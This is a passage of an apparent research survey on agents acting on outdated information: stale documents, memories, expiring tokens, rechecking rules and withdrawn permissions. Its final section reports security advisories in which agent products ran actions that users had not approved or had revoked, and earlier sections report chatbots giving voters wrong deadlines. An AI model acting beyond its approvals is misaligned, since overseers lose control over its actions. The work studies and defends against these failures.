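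The documents were also short, with only a recommendation under a dated heading. Real guidelines include reasons and references, which could make an outdated one more persuasive. An outdated guideline may also carry a notice that it has been replaced, which could make it easier to reject. Most of the models are also old. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.5. The study shows that outdated documents can overturn correct answers, but its percentages are not estimates for the agents companies use at the end of 2026.

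### An end date works better than a publication date

A publication date shows roughly when a recommendation began to apply (a in the interval test), but the agent also needs the date on which it stopped applying (b). Ahmed and colleagues tested how much difference knowing b makes, using 50 reversals for which official sources state that date.

Each model saw the same old document and the same question twice. The first time, the prompt gave a date on which the old rule still held. The second time, it gave a date after the rule had ended. Nothing else changed, and the model had to choose between the old answer and the current one. The score is

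Gₘ = Rₘ(1) − Rₘ(0)

where Rₘ(1) is the share of old answers while the rule was valid and Rₘ(0) is the share after it had ended. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1. A model that ignores the date scores 0, whichever answer it prefers.

The researchers ran the test with the dates alone, with an added sentence stating when the rule stopped applying, and with the same information in a small table.

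| Model | Dates alone | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases when the prompt gave only dates, and in all 50 when it stated the end of validity. The small models improved much less, so an end date in the record is not enough if a weak model reads it.

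Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably work out from ordinary dates whether a document still applies. This is partly because information is missing. A doctor who has only a 2015 guideline and a calendar can't tell whether the guideline has been replaced, and neither can a model unless it learned about the change in training. The explicit versions of the test supply the missing fact, so the model only has to compare two dates. Either way, recording when each rule ended in a document store helps a capable model, while recording only the publication date mostly doesn't.

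An experiment on the two large models supports the view that they compare the dates. The researchers copied the internal numbers that a model had computed for the date of the question while the rule was valid into an otherwise identical prompt in which the rule had ended. The model's preference moved back to the old answer. Copying the numbers for the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the same components also helped the model decide whether one ordinary number was larger than another, so the model seems to use a general ability to compare things. These tests used only 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already switched correctly on them.

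The two small models did poorly when asked whether a medical recommendation was outdated. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled one of the outdated recommendations as superseded and 76 as uncertain. When a separate prompt told Qwen to follow the documents, it still gave a wrong or unclear answer to 36 of 49 questions whose documents it had labelled uncertain.

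### Choosing the version before the model reads it

Since models so often follow an outdated document, it makes sense to keep that document out of the input. Ahmed and colleagues tried a re-ranker, a program that takes the search results and sorts them again. It gives each document a score:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + bonus / 10

Similarity is the cosine measure that ordinary search uses. Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The bonus is 1 if the document contains wording about replacing an earlier rule, and 0 otherwise.

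The index contained one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. Between 53% and 61% of the answers still counted as poisoned. (These rates appear to cover all the questions, including those the models could not answer by themselves, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

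The formula suggests why the gain is small. Suppose the documents in an index span 40 years and the current guideline is four years newer than the old one. The current guideline's age advantage is 0.5 × 4/40 = 0.05, which the old one cancels out if its similarity is 0.1 higher. An outdated guideline can also receive the bonus for replacement wording, because it may state that it replaced an even older one.

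The re-ranker depends on accurate dates. When dates were missing, three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and the fourth got slightly worse. When dates were wrong, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any field, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates. Even with accurate dates, preferring the newest document is only a rule of thumb. That rule would rank last year's commentary above a 1974 statute that is still in force, and a guideline that takes effect next January above the one that applies today.

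*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) records which documents are versions of each other instead of guessing from their dates. In the paper's example, a programmer asks how stable a function was in version 15.14.0 of the JavaScript system Node.js. An ordinary search returns conflicting passages from versions 14, 15 and 16, and the model has no good way to choose between them. Ordinary retrieval looks for the passage c with the highest p(c|q), its probability given the question q. VersionRAG uses p(c|q, v), where v is the version the question is about.

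The software first prepares the documents:

1. A language model reads the opening pages of each file and extracts its title, version and type.
2. The software groups the files that are versions of one document, and sorts the documents into categories.
3. It builds a network with separate entries for categories, documents, versions, passages and changes. Links between the versions record their order.
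4. It splits the text into passages and stores each passage's list of numbers together with its version.
5. It records what changed from each version to the next. It takes this from the publisher's change log if there is one. Otherwise, it compares the two texts line by line and a language model describes the differences.

A language model first works out whether a question is about a document's content, the list of versions or a change between versions. It also identifies which version the question refers to. For a question about content, the software searches only the passages from that version. For the other two kinds, it can follow the links in the network or search the recorded changes. The model then writes its answer from what the software finds.

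Huwiler and colleagues wrote 100 questions about 34 software documents. They compared VersionRAG with ordinary RAG and with GraphRAG, which links the people, things and ideas in a collection but doesn't record the order of versions. The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly with DeepSeek-R1 70B, the strongest of three language models.

| Questions about | Number | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
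|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60 | 77% | 70% | 93% |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 35% | 80% | 100% |
| Changes between versions | 20 | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 58% | 64% | 90% |

VersionRAG correctly answered all twenty content questions that named a version, compared with 55% for ordinary RAG. The hardest questions were the ten about changes not listed in any change log. VersionRAG answered six of these correctly, and no other system answered more than one. Preparing the documents for VersionRAG took about a sixteenth as much text processing as for GraphRAG and cost $0.17 instead of $6.67.

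The advantage shrinks with a weak model. With Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG scored 55% and ordinary RAG 47%, partly because the small model misidentified the intent of about a quarter of the questions. If the software misses a change while preparing the documents, that change stays missing for every later question. Huwiler and colleagues warn that a line-by-line comparison may overlook a changed default setting that affects security.

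The VersionRAG paper predicts that its method will work for law and medicine but does not test it there. One difference that could matter a lot is that a programmer usually knows which version of the software is installed, whereas a patient who asks about a dose doesn't name an edition of the guideline. In law, the right version often depends on when something happened. For example, a question in 2026 about income from 2024 needs the tax rules for 2024. VersionRAG cannot match calendar dates to versions, so it would need the dates when each version was in force as well as the order in which the versions appeared.

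Company documents can be harder still, because the model has no public knowledge to compare them with. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRQA, a benchmark built from 568 invented facts about fictional companies. For each question, the model receives a correct document along with others that are false, irrelevant or outdated. The outdated ones are between six months and three years older than the correct one but read as if they were current, so only the date shows that they are outdated.

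Li and colleagues' remedy favours documents that appear to contain an answer and that lead the model to predict the next word confidently. A well-written outdated document meets both criteria, because neither tests whether the answer is still valid. The remedy produced larger gains on DRQA than on standard benchmarks, but these gains may therefore come mainly from ignoring irrelevant documents.

### Recording that a precedent has ended

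These systems work only if someone enters the end dates. For case law this is laborious, because a court that overrules a precedent announces the change somewhere in a new judgment, and the old text stays unchanged in the database. A language model could in principle read each new judgment and mark the precedents it overrules.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of cases in which the US Supreme Court had explicitly overruled one of its own decisions. They gave each model the full text of the later judgment, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer for 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71%. One common mistake was to leave out some of the overruled cases. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two precedents, but a model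 named only one of them.

GPT-5 was right for 82% of the judgments from 1954 onwards but only 35% of those from before 1882, when judges wrote in a different style. The sample contains just 17 of these early judgments.

Zhang and colleagues also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and wrongly answered "no" in 55 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" in 131 cases. GPT-5's mistake is worse for a database, because a librarian can look into an "unknown", but a wrong "no" leaves an overruled case marked as good law. Both models were right every time when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. They evidently applied the rule that a court can't overrule a future decision, but that rule didn't help them follow the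 judgment itself.

The experiment gave every model the overruling judgment, so it doesn't measure how often models rely on overruled cases. It suggests a database relying on one of these models alone would miss about a quarter of the overrulings. The real task is harder, because Zhang and colleagues left out decisions that a court had only narrowed or criticised, and a legislature can end a precedent's effect without mentioning the case. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may read long judgments better. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, some legal agents already check whether a source is still valid, or retrieve the law as it stood on a chosen day, but both methods depend on how well someone has recorded the dates.

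### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

States United's *AI and Elections* points out that election deadlines and procedures differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election. A voter who is given a rule from an earlier election can miss the deadline.

Chatbots have made such mistakes before. According to Fortune (2024), four out of five chatbots told testers that voters in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before an election. Nevada had allowed registration on election day since 2019.

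In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good checked answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The nonprofit's founder reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% stated an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer out of three, Copilot in one out of four and ChatGPT in one out of ten. The answers across the whole study contained more than 1.5 million citations, so the presence of sources does not guarantee that an answer gives the current rule.

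NPR covered the findings on 2 November in a story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right. The objection matters less for agents, because developers usually build them through the API and can't count on protections that exist only on the website.

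The 13.9% combines stale answers, such as a registration deadline from 2024, with invented ones, such as a date no state ever used, so it does not measure staleness. Bot Mutiny describes one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Those dates may have come from an earlier election or another state, or Claude may have made them up. Researchers could separate the two faults by comparing each wrong date with the calendars of past elections, as drift benchmarks compare a wrong name with former officeholders.

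The voter's loss is the same in both cases. Someone who trusts a deadline that is too late discovers the mistake after registration has closed and can't recover the lost vote. This is a safety problem under the two questions that distinguish safety problems from quality defects. A deadline that is too early is usually harmless, since the voter registers sooner than necessary.

These studies all examine answers, and none documents an agent that filed a form, prescribed a drug or refused a benefit under a repealed rule. Amazon's outdated wiki page did contribute to a real outage, but an engineer took the action, and the page was company guidance, not law. A case involving a repealed rule could also be hard to recognise afterwards, because the agent's record would cite a genuine official document.

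## Memories and earlier observations, and when to check them again

An agent's notes and earlier tool results can go out of date at a set time or because of an event. A download link may work for an hour, and an appointment is over once its date has passed. The record of such information includes b, the end of the validity interval, so an agent that knows the time can tell from the record alone that the information has expired. A customer's address holds until the customer moves, and a file listing holds until somebody edits the folder. The stored copy doesn't change when this happens, so the agent learns b only if it finds out about the event.

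### Links and tokens that expire

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, tested how well agents use tool results that come with a time limit. They call such a result an observation contract and write it as

C = (o, t₀, τ, π)

where o is the item (a link, for example), t₀ the moment when a service issued it, τ its lifetime and π a test of whether anything has altered it. An agent that submits the item o′ at time t′ meets the contract if

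t₀ ≤ t′ < t₀ + τ and π(o′) = 1

The test π matters because many links and tokens contain a digital signature, and changing one character makes the signature invalid.

The benchmark has 33 tasks and runs on a simulated clock. In one task, the agent receives three download links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that starts with the 10-second link gets all three files. If it leaves that link until last, it requests the file after 16 seconds and the server refuses the request.

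The researchers ran 38 models three times on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 77 of 99 attempts (77.8%). Newer versions were not always better. GPT-4o scored 23.2% and GPT-5 scored 70.7%, but GPT-5.1 scored only 48.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 74.7%.

These scores only partly measure how well agents handle time. More than two thirds of the tasks also require the agent to copy long strings exactly, and GPT-5.1 fell short mostly because it gave wrong or altered values. Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of the five tasks that mainly test timing in every run, but its most common failure across the whole benchmark was using something after it had expired. This suggests that it handles a simple deadline well but can miss one when the task makes other demands. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a second attempt at nine tasks it had failed by using something expired, and it succeeded twice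 with a hint about the expiry and twice without one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

An expired token is one of the less dangerous kinds of stale information, because the issuer refuses it and the action fails. Servers can also protect against changes that have no fixed date, for example by attaching a version label to a record and rejecting an edit from an agent that read an earlier version. A note in the agent's own memory has no issuer, so no other system checks whether it is out of date.

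### Dates that pass without an error

An appointment has an end date, but an agent gets no error message if it gives advice about one that is over. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a user returns to an old conversation. In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant keeps notes about fasting and documents. On 5 June, the user comes back and asks how to plan the evening. The assistant can't know whether the user went to the check-up, but it should not recommend fasting for it.

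The researchers collected 940 responses from five models. Within each scenario, they kept the conversation the same and varied the date and how the model could learn it. In the basic version, the model had to call a clock tool to learn the date, and four of the five models nearly always did. Even after reading a clock that showed the appointment had passed, models still treated it as upcoming in 42 of the 92 responses that were clear enough to classify.

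Four of the models showed their reasoning, and in 342 of 346 responses that reasoning mentioned that the date had passed. In 116 of the 346, the model mentioned this and still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

The next table compares the basic version with three that gave the model more help. Each row covers pairs of responses by the same model to the same scenario.

| Help given to the model | Pairs | Treated as upcoming without the help | Treated as upcoming with it |
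|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's request | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| The result of a clock call | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Both dates and whether the appointment has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

Ordinary software can easily compare two dates, so a developer can have the program do it and give the model the result along with the note. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that large models stopped following an old rule once the prompt stated when it had ended. However, a model given this help may assume that a past event took place as planned. Su and colleagues found wording associated with a completed event in 102 of 189 such answers, although nobody had recorded whether the user attended. They counted keywords even in hedged statements, so the true number of unfounded assumptions is lower.

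Models that received the result of a clock call made the mistake more often after a longer absence. They treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. The rate also varied widely between models. With the clock tool, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 responses and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 21, so developers can evidently train models not to make this mistake. All the scenarios were invented and in Chinese, and a language model scored the responses.

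Most of these mistakes would waste an evening of the user's time. But an assistant could do real harm if it reminded someone to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation that had already taken place last month.

### Memories that a later event undoes

If an event has ended a memory's validity, comparing dates won't reveal it. The STALE benchmark by Chao and colleagues tests whether models can work it out from later remarks. It has 400 scenarios, each with an old remark and a newer one that undoes it without saying so. Both sit in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of it about other things. For each scenario, the model answers three kinds of question. With the cyclist who breaks a leg, they are:

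- **A direct question.** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **A request with an outdated premise.** The user rides a bike every day, so what would be a good maintenance plan for it?
- **A request that mentions neither remark.** How should the user commute this week?

The table gives the share of good answers, averaged over conflicts about a single attribute (such as two different home cities) and conflicts in which one change affects something else (such as the broken leg).

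| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Neither remark mentioned | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| CUPMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini-3.1-pro was the best ordinary model. It usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it directly, but it accepted the premise of most requests that assumed the old situation still held.

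Some of the failures are debatable. In STALE, the request with the outdated premise comes from an evaluator who seems to have missed the news. In real use, it would come from the user, and a user who mentions riding every day has just supplied newer evidence than the broken leg, so a sensible assistant might ask before correcting them. This leniency would be dangerous for permissions, because a colleague's assumption that an approval still stands does not renew it. A few of the expected inferences are also uncertain. In one example, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark counts the Portland memory as outdated, but the user could be on holiday.

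LightMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues examined closely, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the requests with an outdated premise, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The main problem arose earlier, when the newer remark arrived. LightMem often found the matching old memory at that point but selected only 3.3% of these old memories for an update. Both versions then stayed in the store, and the old one usually ranked higher.

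CUPMem, the design that the researchers propose, settles such conflicts before anyone asks a question:

1. It extracts from each new conversation whatever may have changed about the user.
2. It collects old memories on the same subject, on subjects that the change could affect, and a few others that look similar. A broken leg leads it to look at memories about commuting.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the matter as unknown.
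4. When a question comes, the answering model may rely only on memories that still hold. Stale ones count as history, and the system blocks premises that depend on them.

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through gains on the direct questions and the outdated premises. On requests that mention neither remark, which come closest to an agent's ordinary work, CUPMem scored 37.5%, well below Gemini-3.1-pro. A better underlying model might help. CUPMem also relies on a prepared list of subjects, and it cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with about 2 cents for LightMem.

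Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *MEME*, found the same weakness in six other memory setups. On average, these answered 2.9% of questions correctly when a change to one fact had altered another, and 1.4% when the change had left the old answer uncertain. An agent that kept its notes in files and used Claude Opus 4.7 did better, at about 70 times the usual cost. *PACMI* (2026) presents a benchmark of 100 cases in which a change has consequences over several steps: new evidence undermines one memory, a second memory that rests on it, and a decision that rests on the second. The benchmark also includes questions about the past, which a system that deletes everything outdated would fail.

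### A rule for checking again

Since an agent can't infer every change from what it has already read, it sometimes has to recheck the source. Rechecking before every step is wasteful. In a simulation for *ERRAND* (2026), Wu, Ding and Huang gave an agent 26 facts about an artificial world and let it work for 2,000 steps while some of them changed. Without checks, it succeeded in 85.8% of the steps that relied on facts that were still true and 6.3% of those that relied on outdated ones. An agent that rechecked eagerly and without limit spent 70.7% of its steps on checks, yet scored 4.5 percentage points lower than one that had a limited budget and chose its checks by their value.

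A simple rule for choosing needs only four quantities. Suppose that changes to a piece of information arrive at random at an average rate r, and that the agent last confirmed it a time d ago. Divide d into n short intervals. The chance of a change in any one of them is about rd/n, so the chance of no change at all is (1 − rd/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rd) as n grows. The probability that the information has changed is therefore

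p = 1 − exp(−rd)

If acting on outdated information would cost L and a check costs c, the agent should check when

(1 − exp(−rd)) × L > c

Suppose one agent is about to pay an invoice based on an approval, and another is about to tell someone when a shop opens.

| | Approval for a payment | Opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between changes | 200 days | 1 year |
| Age of the information | 6 hours | 1 day |
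| Probability of a change, p | 0.12% | 0.27% |
| Loss if it has changed, L | $50,000 | $2 |
| Expected loss, p × L | about $62 | about half a cent |
| Cost of a check, c | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Decision | Check | Do not check |

The approval is newer than the opening hours and less likely to have changed, but the possible loss is 25,000 times larger. Solving the rule for d gives the age at which a check begins to pay:

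d* = −ln(1 − c/L) / r

This is about 1.8 days for the opening hours and about 3.5 seconds for the approval, so in practice the agent should confirm the approval before every payment of this size. If a check is more trouble than a mistake would be, the agent never needs to check.

The most similar published rule is in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. Any score based only on the memory, such as its age or the agent's confidence in it, would be the same for both shipments.

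AMV-Guard is software that runs after an agent chooses an action and before the action is executed. It identifies the facts the action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change what the agent does. The tests covered 640 cases, each run three times. The adaptive version in the table uses the result of each check to choose the next one.

| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed |
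|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| AMV, static version | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard, adaptive | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

Checking everything still let harmful actions through, probably because some facts in the test had no source to consult and some sources gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard could also decline to act, and often did. The zero refers only to the software's own decisions, and the paper's separate "raw harm" rate was still 7.0%, down from 68.8% without checks. Two thirds of the proposed actions would have been harmful, far more than in ordinary work, so the figures can be used to compare policies but not to predict how many accidents a company would avoid.

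### Where the rule can fail

The rule assumes that someone knows r. According to *ToolCaching* (2026), the result of an encyclopedia query may stay valid for weeks and a sensor reading for seconds. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates half-lives, the time after which an item has an even chance of having changed. Dividing 0.693 by the half-life gives r. The half-lives run from 30 seconds for traffic and weather, through 15 hours for financial and other news, to 16 days for company facts and 22 days for "timeless" facts about history. These estimates come from automated visits to web pages, so the 22-day figure probably reflects edits to the pages rather than changes in the facts. In an early measurement, live scoreboards blocked the visits, which made sports scores look more stable than news.

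A rough estimate is often enough. Skipping the check on the approval would be the right choice only if its estimated rate of change were at least about 6,000 times too high. A twofold error would change the decision about the opening hours, but a mistake there costs half a cent on average. The dangerous estimate is a very low rate for something whose change would be serious, such as a dose limit that a developer has classed as a fact that never changes.

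An agent might instead learn from experience which of its memories have become unreliable. Its ordinary work provides some evidence, since an agent that takes a road finds out whether it is open. The scheduler of Wu and colleagues uses such evidence before it runs a separate check. Many memory systems keep a score for each memory, adding a point when it leads to a right answer and subtracting one when it leads to a wrong answer. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, show why these scores react slowly to change. Suppose a change makes a memory right 75% of the time instead of 95%. The memory still gains three points for every one it loses, so its score keeps rising. They calculate that in this case a failure should count about seven times as much as a success.

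The researchers edited some facts and asked questions about them. The usual scores let through 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the researchers' method. Both approaches need someone or something to mark answers as right or wrong. An agent relying on an approval gets no such feedback, because a payment goes through even when it is unwanted.

The formula also assumes that changes come at random moments, but many rules change on fixed dates. Suppose a tax table changes every 1 January. If an agent reads it on 30 December and uses it on 2 January, the formula, with a rate of one change a year, gives a 0.8% chance that the information is outdated, although it certainly is. If the agent reads the table on 2 January and uses it on 30 December, the formula gives 63%, although nothing has changed. If the end date is known, software should store it and compare dates, as with the appointments.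 Changes can also depart from the expected schedule, and in the simulations by Wu and colleagues, policies that relied on fixed half-lives broke down when this happened.

What an agent reads can also be evidence that a memory is out of date. If someone mentions breaking a leg, the memory that they cycle to work becomes doubtful at once, whether it is a day or a year old. A good system would raise p whenever it reads something like this, but the STALE results show that current models are unreliable at noticing. The rule works best as a fallback for changes that don't show up in anything the agent has read.

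Some things also change back. A closed road reopens, and a product returns to stock. For these, Wu and colleagues use a rate λ at which the fact stops holding and a rate μ at which it starts to hold again. Starting from a confirmed fact, the probability that it no longer holds after a time d is

q = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)d))

When μ = 0, this reduces to the simple rule. If a road closes and reopens at equal rates, q never rises above 50% as the information ages, whereas the simple rule's estimate would approach 100%. The simple rule is still better for permissions, because renewed consent may come with new conditions.

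If the agent is already almost sure that a note is wrong, a check is usually a waste, because the agent can stop using the note. The simple rule misses this, since p × L only grows with age. Wu and colleagues therefore put the value of a check at

min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}

where ℓ is the loss from using an outdated fact and g is the benefit that the agent forgoes by ignoring a fact that still holds. The value is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest in between.

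Sources make mistakes as well. Let v be the probability that a source answers correctly. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on when a memory is safe to act on, use Bayes' rule to find the probability that the information is wrong even though the source has confirmed it:

p⁺ = p(1 − v) / ((1 − p)v + p(1 − v))

If the system that confirms approvals is right 99% of the time, a confirmation lowers the probability that the approval has lapsed from 0.12% to about 0.0013%. The expected loss on the $50,000 payment falls from $62 to 63 cents, so the check is still well worth making. But if postponing a payment costs $20, even a confirmed approval leaves an expected loss of more than that for payments above roughly $1.6 million. The agent should then decline without checking, because it shouldn't go ahead whichever answer it gets, and ask for a more reliable form of confirmation.

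The formula assumes that the source's errors are random. If the source is a stored copy that nobody updates, it will return the old value every time, and repeating the check adds nothing. Linking each memory to its original record helps. In the setting of *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), one request through such a link returns both the old record and any newer one that has replaced it, so an agent misses the correction only if it spends its limited checks on something else.

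Finally, the rule assumes that nothing changes after the check. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) instead judges a decision when the agent carries it out. By the same formula, waiting an hour after the check would add back about $10 of expected loss on the $50,000 payment.

A dollar figure for L is also a crude way to describe an injury. Wang and colleagues add a separate limit on the probability of serious harm, so that a low average cost can't by itself justify an action. Developers could also require a check for any action that could contribute to a serious loss listed in the hazard analysis, whatever the formula gives. Some caches already limit reuse automatically, but by age, not by what the agent is about to do.

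### How people decide

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) compares models' decisions about when to check information again with people's judgments. Its dataset, TicToc, which was later revised, covers 76 scenarios, from share prices to university degree requirements. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 with a clear verdict.

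The score averages how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that always calls the tool therefore gets 50%, the same as one that guesses. None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best model scored about 55%.

With timestamps, most models called the tool more often, whether or not people wanted a check. They also called it more often in long conversations than in short ones with similar time gaps, so they may have treated the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did little better, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

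Prompts reminding the models to be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect. Prompts with detailed examples of when to check improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on people's judgements produced large gains in five small models, including on scenarios left out of the training. The models in the study are much older than the best models available at the end of 2026, so the 65% is not a limit on what agents can do now.

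It is less clear that agents should imitate these judgements. The instructions asked people to consider how much time had passed and how fast the information changes, which correspond to d and r in the rule, but did not mention how serious a mistake would be. The class of slow-changing information includes tax regulations, public health screening guidelines, a drug database and pilots' emergency procedures, along with airport codes and a streaming service's catalogue. This grouping mostly reflects how often these things change. But the longest gap in this class is six months, so the dataset contains no judgements about a regulation that an agent read two years ago.

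Suppose a drug's listed interactions and a streaming catalogue both change about once a year, and an agent looked up both three days ago. Each result has a 0.8% chance of being outdated. If a wrong answer about a film costs the user $1, the expected loss is 0.8 cents, and a one-cent check isn't worth it. If a missed drug interaction leads to harm that a hospital values at $100,000, the expected loss is about $800. People who followed the TicToc instructions had no reason to treat the two cases differently, and a model trained on their answers would probably skip both checks.

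## Permissions withdrawn while an agent is working

An agent that doubts a drug's listed interactions can look them up again, often in more than one place. It can't check a permission against independent evidence in the same way, because a permission depends on someone's decision and can end even if nothing else changes. An agent can therefore fix a bug correctly, test the fix and publish it to the right server, using only current data, even though it no longer has permission to publish.

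Testing an agent's work doesn't reveal that a permission has been withdrawn, because the withdrawal doesn't introduce an error into the work. Finding out whether the permission still holds requires asking the person who gave it or checking a system that records their decisions.

### The check-to-use gap

Suppose a manager approves a new version of a company's website. At 14:00 an agent confirms the approval and starts the final tests. At 14:05 the manager withdraws the approval because the legal department objects to one page. At 14:10 the agent publishes the site. The ten minutes between confirming the approval and relying on it are the check-to-use gap.

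A careful developer may have added a check just before publication. Such a check typically compares the files, the server and the settings with those the manager approved. Here they are identical, so the check passes and the site goes live. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, uses a similar deployment to show that a version check can't detect a withdrawn approval. The files and the approval have different owners, and either can change without the other. (With GitHub's `create_repository`, the approval stood and the program that interpreted the call had changed.)

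Check-to-use gaps are common in agent tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark of 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each of which needs at least two tool calls. In the reference solutions for 56 of these tasks, one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. A change between the two calls could cause trouble, but the count doesn't measure how often that happens. The paper's examples, such as emails and calendars, also involve facts rather than permissions.

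They also tried three defences with GPT-4o: rewriting the user's request, monitoring for risky pairs of calls, and fusing two calls into one. Together, these reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable gap from 12% to 8%. The researchers had labelled 55 of 66 plans vulnerable by hand, which is hard to reconcile with that 12%. The 12% figure probably counts only the gaps that the automatic monitor recognised, about one in seven.

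Combining two calls into one shortened the average gap in the messaging tasks from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such gaps in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. Adding a check just before each action cut the gaps from seconds to about a tenth of a second. A shorter gap leaves less time for something to change, but it doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. For example, checking the version one millisecond before publication would still have let the website go live.

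### Approvals that covered too little or lasted too long

Deployed products have had related faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which are notices of flaws the vendor has since fixed, for the code editor Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw. In each case, the product made a lasting change that went beyond what a user or operator had approved.

In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval had never covered the action. One product displayed a command for approval but left out some of its arguments. Another applied an approval for one folder to a different folder. These approvals weren't stale, because nothing had changed between the approval and the action.

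In the other five, something changed after the approval was given, but the product still treated the approval as valid. In four of these, the approved object changed. For example, someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it, and the product ran the new text. In the fifth, an action waiting in a queue still ran after the operator had tightened the policy. This is the only one of the 17 advisories in which the permission itself changed. The advisories are therefore good evidence that products attach approvals too loosely to actions, but little evidence of how often products ignore a withdrawal. Thirteen of the 17 also concern a single product, OpenClaw. The closest match is from outside AI. A version of Jenkins, a program for building and testing software, would rebuild a project with a script whose approval an administrator had revoked.

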